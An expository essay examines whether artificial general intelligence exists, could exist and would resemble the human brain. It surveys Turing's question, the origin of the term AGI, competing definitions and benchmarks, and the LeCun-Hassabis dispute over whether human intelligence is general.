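# Whether artificial general intelligence exists or could exist, and whether it would resemble the human brain

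## The three questions and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. People usually measure such a machine against human breadth and skill, but they disagree about how wide the range has to be. People arguing about AGI tend to mix up three questions: whether it exists today, whether it could exist at all, and whether it would be built like a human brain and behave like a human being.

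### Existence, possibility and resemblance

The existence question concerns particular systems at a particular date and can be answered by examining them. The possibility question also covers machines that have not been built. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a reader who wanted to settle his question by testing the few computers then running. He replied that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". His question would have stayed open even if every machine of 1950 had failed the test, and it would stay open if every machine of 2026 failed.

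A working AGI would prove that AGI is possible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it is impossible. "Possible" here means that the laws of nature and the limits of computation permit such a machine, even if it is too expensive or difficult for anyone to build.

The resemblance question is separate again. A system can be general or not, and brain-like or not, and none of the four combinations contradicts itself:

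| | Brain-like | Unlike a brain |
|---|---|---|
| General | Imagined: a computer simulation of a whole human brain, accurate enough to do whatever the original could | Imagined: a program that runs a mine, learns Finnish and plans a lawsuit by searching through explicit rules, with no parts resembling nerve cells |
| Not general | Real: a detailed computer simulation of a small piece of rat cortex (the outer layer of the brain) | Real: Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |

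Whether any existing machine belongs in the top row is the existence question. The table shows only that the descriptions of both imagined cases make sense, not that nature allows them. That is still enough to rule out the common shortcut of judging whether a machine is general by how closely it resembles the brain. Someone who shows that a chatbot lacks a feature of the brain would also need to argue that generality requires that feature before concluding that the chatbot isn't general. Likewise, finding brain-like activity inside a machine doesn't show that the machine can do very much.

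Two systems can behave alike even if they are built differently. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any "discrete-state machine", meaning any machine that jumps between clearly distinct states. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers could not tell the original from the mimic. Identical computers can also behave quite differently if they run different programs. Turing warned against judging likeness by materials. Computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but he thought this similarity superficial because Charles Babbage had designed a fully mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

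### Narrow AI, neural networks, language models and benchmarks

Narrow AI can do only one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, which played chess better than any human alive but could not play draughts. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* puts nearly all current AI in this class. That is hard to reconcile with programs that translate, write software and explain tax law without being rebuilt for each task. Breadth comes in degrees, and a system can handle far more kinds of task than Deep Blue but still far fewer than a person.

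Most of today's broad systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is another adjustable number and *y* is the output. A common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, with inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and *b* = 0, the total is 1 − 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.4. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the total is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. Designers stack units in layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and large networks have many billions of weights. The name comes from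 a loose analogy with nerve cells.

Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a single number for the error, which researchers call the loss, *L*. It then works out how *L* would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

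*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The step size *η* is small, and the program repeats the procedure over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes the final weights by hand, so the people who build a network often cannot explain how it works. Turing had wanted to allow for machines that work even though their makers, having used largely experimental methods, can't satisfactorily describe how they operate.

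A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Very different kinds of knowledge can lower the loss. Grammar helps to predict the end of a sentence, and arithmetic helps to predict what follows an equals sign. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a search engine. LLMs are at the centre of the current AGI debate because a single trained network handles thousands of tasks that nobody specifically programmed it to do.

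Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for example five hundred mathematics problems scored by the share of correct final answers. The score describes performance on those tasks under those conditions. Any claim about generality must extend that result to other tasks, which is unreliable if the training text contained the problems or the developers tuned the system to that kind of problem. Researchers also cannot assume that a machine with one ability has the others that tend to accompany it in people. A person who does well in a law exam, for example, can probably also follow a recipe and notice when a client is upset.

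### From Turing's question to the term AGI

Turing's paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" He thought this question was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly.

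He also raised what is in effect the resemblance question. Machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so a test of imitation would be unfair to them. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine plays the game well anyway. The reply is fair but incomplete. Success would be some evidence of thinking, but a machine might fail only because it was bad at pretending to be human.

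Artificial intelligence got its name from the Dartmouth summer project of 1956. Its organisers worked from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. A year later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, which they and J. C. Shaw presented in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the goal as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description, which a person had to supply. Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

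That future kept moving further off, and much of the field turned to problems that promised quicker results, such as recognising speech. Aiming to build general-purpose systems became slightly embarrassing. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview of the field on a Temple University website, "human-level AI" and similar topics became "less taboo" only after several decades, around the mid-2000s.

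The term AGI already existed by then. Its earliest known use is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and that they did not have to be conscious. He thought it realistic to expect machines "only roughly anthropomorphic" that would develop through unexpected forms. So the earliest known definition already separated generality from resemblance to the brain, although "complexity and speed"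 adds a physical comparison that a definition based on ability would not need.

The paper had little to do with the term's later spread. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while citations generally give 2007.

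The editors had two objections to the rival label "strong AI". They thought its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly insulting name for something like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, which is separate from how much the computer can do. Goertzel liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He liked "general" less, because he thought no real system would ever be totally general.

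Wang and Goertzel later described the working view that the research community had settled on, of intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. They left the exact definition for the field to debate. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) presents the subject as a return to the original goals of AI and covers biologically inspired approaches as well as mathematical and engineering ones.

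### Humans as the reference case

Nearly every description of AGI mentions people. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes a system with "humanlike adaptability and creativity". Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defined "general intelligent action" as having the same scope as human action. One reason for the comparison is practical, since humans now do the work that machines might take over, and tests of human ability already exist. The other is that humans are the only widely accepted example of general intelligence this broad, though some researchers dispute that human intelligence is general.

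Using humans to set the scope of general intelligence is a reasonable convention, but inferring its nature from them is much riskier. In our one example, general intelligence comes together with nerve cells, a body, sleep, a long childhood, emotions and spoken language. Some of these may be necessary and others may be accidents of evolution, but we can't tell which from this example alone. Having billions of humans to study doesn't help, since they all inherited the same basic design.

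Insects and bats fly without feathers, on wings that evolved separately from those of birds, so nineteenth-century inventors could already tell that flight doesn't require feathers. A similar comparison can't show which features of the human brain are essential to general intelligence, because there is no agreed example of it besides humans. Crows and octopuses are clever, and octopus brains are laid out very differently from ours, but few people would credit either animal with intelligence as broad as a human's.

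A result in probability theory that goes back to Laplace shows how little we can generalize from one case. Suppose that some unknown fraction of all possible general intelligences share a given feature, that every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that humans are a random draw. If humans have the feature, the probability that the next *m* cases all have it is 2/(*m* + 2). This is two in three for the next case but one in six for the next ten together, and it approaches zero as *m* grows. A single example therefore gives modest support to a prediction about the next general intelligence and almost none to a claim about all of them. Even this overstates the support, because engineers do not draw their designs from the process that produced humans.

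Newell and Simon held that a "physical symbol system", roughly a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns and has processes for creating and changing structures built from them, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The two halves of this claim need different evidence. One symbol system that achieved general intelligence would be strong evidence that symbol systems can suffice. Necessity means that any system with general intelligence, whatever its origin, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, so one counterexample would refute it. Newell and Simon accepted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They also compared it to the germ theory of disease, but that theory survived the discovery that many diseases have other causes, whereas a claim of necessity can't survive exceptions.

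A claim about all general intelligences can rest on better grounds than the human example. Some features follow from the definition. For example, a system that learns must retain something from its experience, so it needs some kind of memory. Other features might follow from a proof about what certain tasks require. A claim about the machines people will probably build is easier to defend than one about what any such machine must be. Developers train LLMs on human writing and borrow ideas from neuroscience, so the first AGI might resemble humans more than a randomly chosen general intelligence would, for reasons unrelated to what general intelligence requires.

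## What general intelligence is taken to mean

Researchers and companies define AGI in at least five different ways. Some definitions are based on what a system can learn, and others on what employers pay people to do. One is meant to avoid any reference to humans.

### Reward across many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit people, animals and machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten existing definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

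To make this mathematical, they treat an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias should change its guess. They allow every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is then

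*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment and the sum runs over all the allowed environments. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. They needed unequal weights because weight can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. They chose these weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial that fits just as well gives 58.

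Suppose only two environments exist, one of 3 bits and one of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the simple one and 0.4 in the complex one scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent with these rewards reversed scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. A perfect reward of 1 in the complex environment adds as much to the score as a reward of 0.25 in the simple one.

The formula doesn't account for how the agent works or how long it takes. A machine that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out *K* in every case. *K* also depends on the programming language, so in the toy case a different language could swap the two lengths and reverse the agents' ranking.

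A system that runs a hospital superbly but is mediocre at short number games is a hard case for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Any program that simulates a hospital is enormously long, so the measure gives that environment almost no weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. The hospital example suggests one reason to do so, which is that simplicity may be a good guide to which hypothesis is true but not to which tasks matter.

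### Skill and the ability to gain it

A young child learns faster than an adult, but the adult can do more, so which of them is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means learning quickly or being able to do more. Legg and Hutter favor learning quickly, although their formula still counts rewards that an agent earns through knowledge somebody built into it.

The AI researcher François Chollet tries to subtract that knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is what it meets in practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations depart from the practice ones. Stripped of its weightings, the measure is roughly the average,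 over the tasks in scope, of

(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

If two systems learn to play the same unfamiliar game equally well, both starting with 10 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990, the denominators (prior knowledge plus practice) are 20 and 1,000. The first system therefore counts as fifty times more intelligent on that game.

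Chollet separates skill from intelligence because developers can increase a program's skill by training it on more data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet also imagines a lookup table that copies the action stored for the most similar past situation, which could solve any video game if it had unlimited practice data. In his formal set-up, the intelligent system is whatever produces the game-playing program, and the program is its output.

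This definition gives no credit for expertise itself, and some critics think it leaves out too much. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether a system must set its own goals or can simply respond to prompts. It also warns that ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark Chollet built on his definition, may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

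This measure is hard to apply to language models. If a model solves a new kind of puzzle after two examples, its experience could be counted as just those two examples or could also include the trillions of words it was trained on. If the count starts after training, what the model learned in training is prior knowledge. Either way, the measure should count any knowledge relevant to the puzzle against the model, but nobody knows how to determine the amount from billions of weights.

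### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its output, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and how the systems acquired their abilities. Because "systems" is plural, a large collection of narrow programs might qualify if together they covered enough jobs.

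Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that definitions of this kind don't settle whether to compare a machine with the best person at each task, someone picked at random or an average. "Most" is also ambiguous. In an economy of ten workers where four specialists earn 60 per cent of the wages, a machine that outperforms only those four can do most of the work by value but less than half by headcount. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts by value. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing what it is, and he would call AI "transformative" once agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

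The definition is hard to apply to work that machines have already made cheap. Clerks once earned a living by doing sums by hand, but calculators now do them for almost nothing, so hardly anyone thinks of arithmetic as valuable work. Each such success removes a task from the list of valuable work, so a machine could keep improving without ever being able to do most of what remains. Using the jobs of a fixed year would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't specify one.

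OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a cruder test, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. The figure makes more sense as a contract term. Fletcher and Khan connect it to an agreement that Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI built, so the two companies needed a way to decide when that exclusion begins.

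### Depth crossed with breadth

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis is breadth, which is either narrow or general. The other is depth, for which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, gives these levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled human |
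| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Level 0 is for systems without AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's examples, which include Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system and the chess program Stockfish as a narrow Superhuman one. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach it on most tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that Morris and colleagues require neither consciousness nor a body, although physical abilities make a system more general. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI, so a weak form of AGI already existed under their scheme.

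The word "most" is also a problem here. Read literally, the scheme counts a system as a Virtuoso AGI if it performs at the 99th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and is very poor at the rest. A system at the 49th percentile on every task would fall short of Competent, though it would probably be more useful to work with. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating breadth as a yes-or-no matter and propose several levels of generality instead. Fletcher and Khan object that the scheme doesn't settle which tasks count or how to sample them.

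Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), shifts from tasks to mental abilities and offers a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Endigest, an automated news digest, lists ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and describes a protocol for comparing each system's scores with those of a demographically representative sample of people. Such a sample is an easier standard than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public contest to build the tests, so at that point it was mostly a plan for measurement.

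### Ten domains from human testing

Hendrycks and colleagues had already taken a similar approach in October 2025. They define AGI as a machine that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list has ten broad domains, each worth 10 points split among smaller abilities. A system's score is the sum of its points, and it needs all 100 to count as AGI.

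| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

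The three memory domains account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. It scored zero on storage, which includes recalling the plot of a story from the day before. In retrieval, it lost all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It lost another 7 points on speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly. Both models are old by late 2026, so their totals illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

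Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one option and that a total can mislead. For example, a system with 90 points but no long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that comparison is right, the domain scores shouldn't simply be added. But multiplying the ten scores would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, which would hide a great deal of progress. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total, which seems better.

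Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", where a strength covers for a weakness. Developers can paste weeks of notes into a model's working memory to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or attach a search engine because its recall is unreliable. They say the first workaround takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who only cares about results could reply that people also use aids, such as diaries, to make up for their limited memory.

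The deeper objection is to using human tests on machines at all. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, called such tests "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. A computer can repeat a million digits without having any of the other abilities that accompany a good memory for digits in people. The ten domains are also based on how people differ from one another, and a machine's failures may not fall into the same groups.

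*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) adds some evidence. It compared language models' results on ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that a higher score on one often didn't go with a higher score on the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may vote for a pleasant style, and a mismatch doesn't show which measure is at fault. Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is less open to this criticism than an ordinary IQ test, because it checks many abilities directly instead of inferring them all from a few puzzles. They also advise testers to reword the questions in case a developer trained a model on them. But the choice and weighting of abilities still come from humans.

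### One system, five verdicts

A system could prove new theorems, write excellent software, read and write well, and follow a long conversation, but keep nothing from one session to the next and have no body.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the system a score but sets no pass mark. Lacking a body doesn't affect the score, because the agent and environment exchange only symbols, but lacking memory does affect it wherever rewards depend on earlier sessions. In the toy case, if the system is perfect in the 3-bit environment but earns nothing in the 5-bit one, which needs long memory, it gets 80 per cent of the possible score. If only the 3-bit environment needs long memory, it gets 20 per cent.

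Chollet would disregard the theorems and the software until somebody had tested the system on unfamiliar tasks. If it learned very quickly within a session, it would score well even though it forgets everything overnight.

The system almost certainly fails to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Mathematics and programming are a small part of paid work, and many other jobs require physical labor or remembering what happened the week before. The definition does not rule out workarounds, though, so a good way of storing and retrieving notes could make up for the missing memory in some desk jobs.

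On the DeepMind grid, the system is a narrow Expert or Virtuoso in its two fields. It may also be an Emerging AGI if it does most other tasks about as well as an unskilled person. Its lack of lasting memory will make it worse at tasks that involve learning new skills.

Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system 10 points for mathematics and none for memory storage, so it can't score above 90 even with full marks elsewhere. Their scoring has no separate domain for programming. The charter's definition is the only one the system could fail for lacking a body, but its lack of memory can count against it under all five definitions.

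### Whether generality needs a stated yardstick

Every one of those verdicts depends on a choice of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that strong claims about AGI that leave the tasks unstated are not false but "undefined". He writes AGI as a relation,

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*)

in which *A* is the agent and *T* is a family of tasks. Here *μ* is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, *Π* measures performance, and *B* is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The agent has to satisfy nine axioms, which cover such things as learning within a task, transferring knowledge to new tasks and judging its own chances of success. The axiom for breadth is

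P(*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

for a task *τ* drawn at random from *μ*. In words, the agent must reach the pass mark *θ* on all but a fraction *δ* of the tasks.

His proof that generality is relative uses one task the agent does well and one it does badly. The agent passes if all the probability is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. So the result can depend on the distribution, but each of these distributions contains a single task, and nobody would call a machine general for passing one task. It remains an open question whether the result would also differ among the distributions that people would seriously propose.

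Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but his theorem supports less than that because it requires a change bigger than the tolerance *δ*. Suppose *δ* is 5 per cent and the agent fails 4 per cent of tasks. Mixing in 1 per cent of a task it always fails raises its failure rate to 4.96 per cent, which is still within the tolerance, while mixing in 2 per cent raises it to 5.92 per cent, which isn't. An arbitrarily small change can therefore destroy generality only if the agent is already right at the limit.

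He also proves that the lowest average score an agent could get under any distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task. A machine that had to be general under every distribution would therefore need to succeed at every task, which no human does and none of the five definitions requires.

He also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, but his agents all work within a fixed budget. A tester with a finite list of tasks and a time limit can run the agent and see whether it succeeds. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect test for all agents, and a tester could still gather good statistical evidence about a particular one.

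Despite these objections, generality is still relative to a distribution of tasks, and Majumdar is not the only one to accept this. Chollet had already tied intelligence to a scope of tasks, and Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They all still think general intelligence is worth measuring. Fluency in French also depends on the range of conversations considered, so examiners state which range they mean. Majumdar's framework allows the same approach, since he accepts claims about a stated class of distributions as well as about a single one. If a system passes under every distribution in a reasonable class, there is no need to choose one.

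So whether AGI exists is a meaningful question. Once somebody has listed the tasks, for example, this claim is true or false on any given date: "Some machine can do nine in ten of the tasks that office workers did in 2025, at least as well as the median worker and within the same working day." A forecast of when that claim will become true would also be meaningful, although Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors".

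Facts alone don't determine how to measure general intelligence. People who agree to use human tasks can still weight them by hours, by wages or equally across mental abilities, and they may get different answers without anyone making a mistake. Evaluators should at least choose the measure before they see the results, because someone who picks the tasks, the pass mark and the budget afterwards can get almost any verdict they like.

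## Whether general intelligence exists at all, even in humans

Using people as the standard for AGI assumes that they are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed with him the same month.

### LeCun's argument and Hassabis's reply

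LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Put as premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

1. Evolution specialised human abilities for the tasks that mattered to survival.
2. People do badly at many tasks outside that range.
3. People mostly can't see the tasks they fail at.
4. Therefore human generality is an illusion, and "general intelligence" is only a misleading name for human-level intelligence.

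His main example is chess. Playing well requires searching a branching tree of possible moves, and people are too slow and have too little memory to search far. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had earlier told an audience in Paris that "AGI" was a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

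Computers beat grandmasters at chess, which shows that people are far from the best possible players. This is well known, so chess is a poor example of a limitation that people overlook. It also concerns depth of skill more than breadth. Someone who plays chess, cooks, argues and repairs bicycles has a wide range of abilities even if a machine does one of them much better.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but wrote that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

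Judging generality by what a system could do with unlimited time, memory and data makes it too easy to achieve. A home computer from 1985 is also an approximate Turing machine, and with enough time and storage it could run any program somebody wrote for it. Nobody would call it intelligent as it came out of the box. Unlike a person, it can't work out what to do from a modest amount of experience, and assuming unlimited resources hides that difference.

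In a report carried by Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, but he objected to equating "general" with "human-level" because people are, in his view, systems optimised for efficiency in narrow domains. Efficiency matters because being able to solve a problem eventually is of little use when time is limited. A person could in principle run a chess program with pencil and paper, but at one operation a second, it would take about 32 years to do what a computer performing a billion operations a second does in one second.

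Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. If evolution had specialised people as narrowly as LeCun suggests, it would be hard to explain how they learned to do so many things their ancestors never needed to do. This evidence is somewhat biased, because people only invent games that people can play. Building civilisation also took millions of people thousands of years, with the help of writing and many other tools. Even so, the same kind of brain learned to do all of it, which counts against narrow specialisation.

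### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult has many widely useful abilities, such as planning and abstract thought. The other is that people can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model of it.

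The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because someone can list thousands of tasks, such as plumbing, medicine and chess, without mentioning humans, then check how many a person could learn. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, describes humans as "capable of learning anything not everything". No one lives long enough to master every trade, but a child could be trained in almost any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues would call "anything" an exaggeration, because people can't learn to echolocate as well as a bat.

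They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject all the well-known ones:

- Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, so they judge strong performance on it infeasible for any machine with finite resources.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult is inconsistent, in their view, because human cognition isn't general.
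- They consider OpenAI's charter unassessable, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

The complaint about inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "total". A general store doesn't stock everything, and nobody thinks its name is a contradiction.

Their replacement for AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance to be the benchmark. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, and from world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions.

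They reply to Hassabis, and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him, that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Another objection is that this is only semantics. They respond that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, and that believing humans are general has led people to aim at imitating humans, which is too modest a goal.

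Goldfeder and colleagues agree with the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. But they distinguish relying on expert knowledge from focusing on one kind of task. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts how proteins fold, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the program will still do better if it works only on proteins.

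SAI's definition counts tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues don't define. Like the definitions they reject, SAI depends on which tasks somebody chooses and how they weight them, and it can't be assessed until someone makes those choices.

It is also unclear how much of the idea of generality they reject. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, but a system that could become expert at either, and at anything else a person can do, would be extremely broad. They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it specialises internally, for example by sending each question to a different part of its network, though to the user that would still be one machine that does many things.

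LeCun seems to object to the term more than to the idea. The LessWrong discussion quotes him as accepting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which many people would call AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued in May 2026 that intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training, and that current language models lack it. Hassabis, who thought AGI possible within five years, also cares about how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. They disagree much more about which machines can handle such problems than about whether that ability matters.

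### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides refer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Wolpert had proved a version for learning a year earlier. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the result as saying that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. For yes/no questions, the learning version can be written as

(1/|*F*|) · Σ acc(*a*, *f*) = 1/2

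where *F* is the set of all the rules that fit the examples seen so far, |*F*| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every rule *f* in the set. The term acc(*a*, *f*) is the share of unseen cases that the learning method *a* gets right if *f* is the true rule. The average is one half for every method, however clever or stupid.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the true rule labels each of them 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. If a learner finds out that A and B are both 1, two rules remain, one that labels C as 1 and one that labels it 0. Whichever label the learner predicts for C, it is right under one of these rules and wrong under the other, so knowing the labels of A and B doesn't help it predict C.

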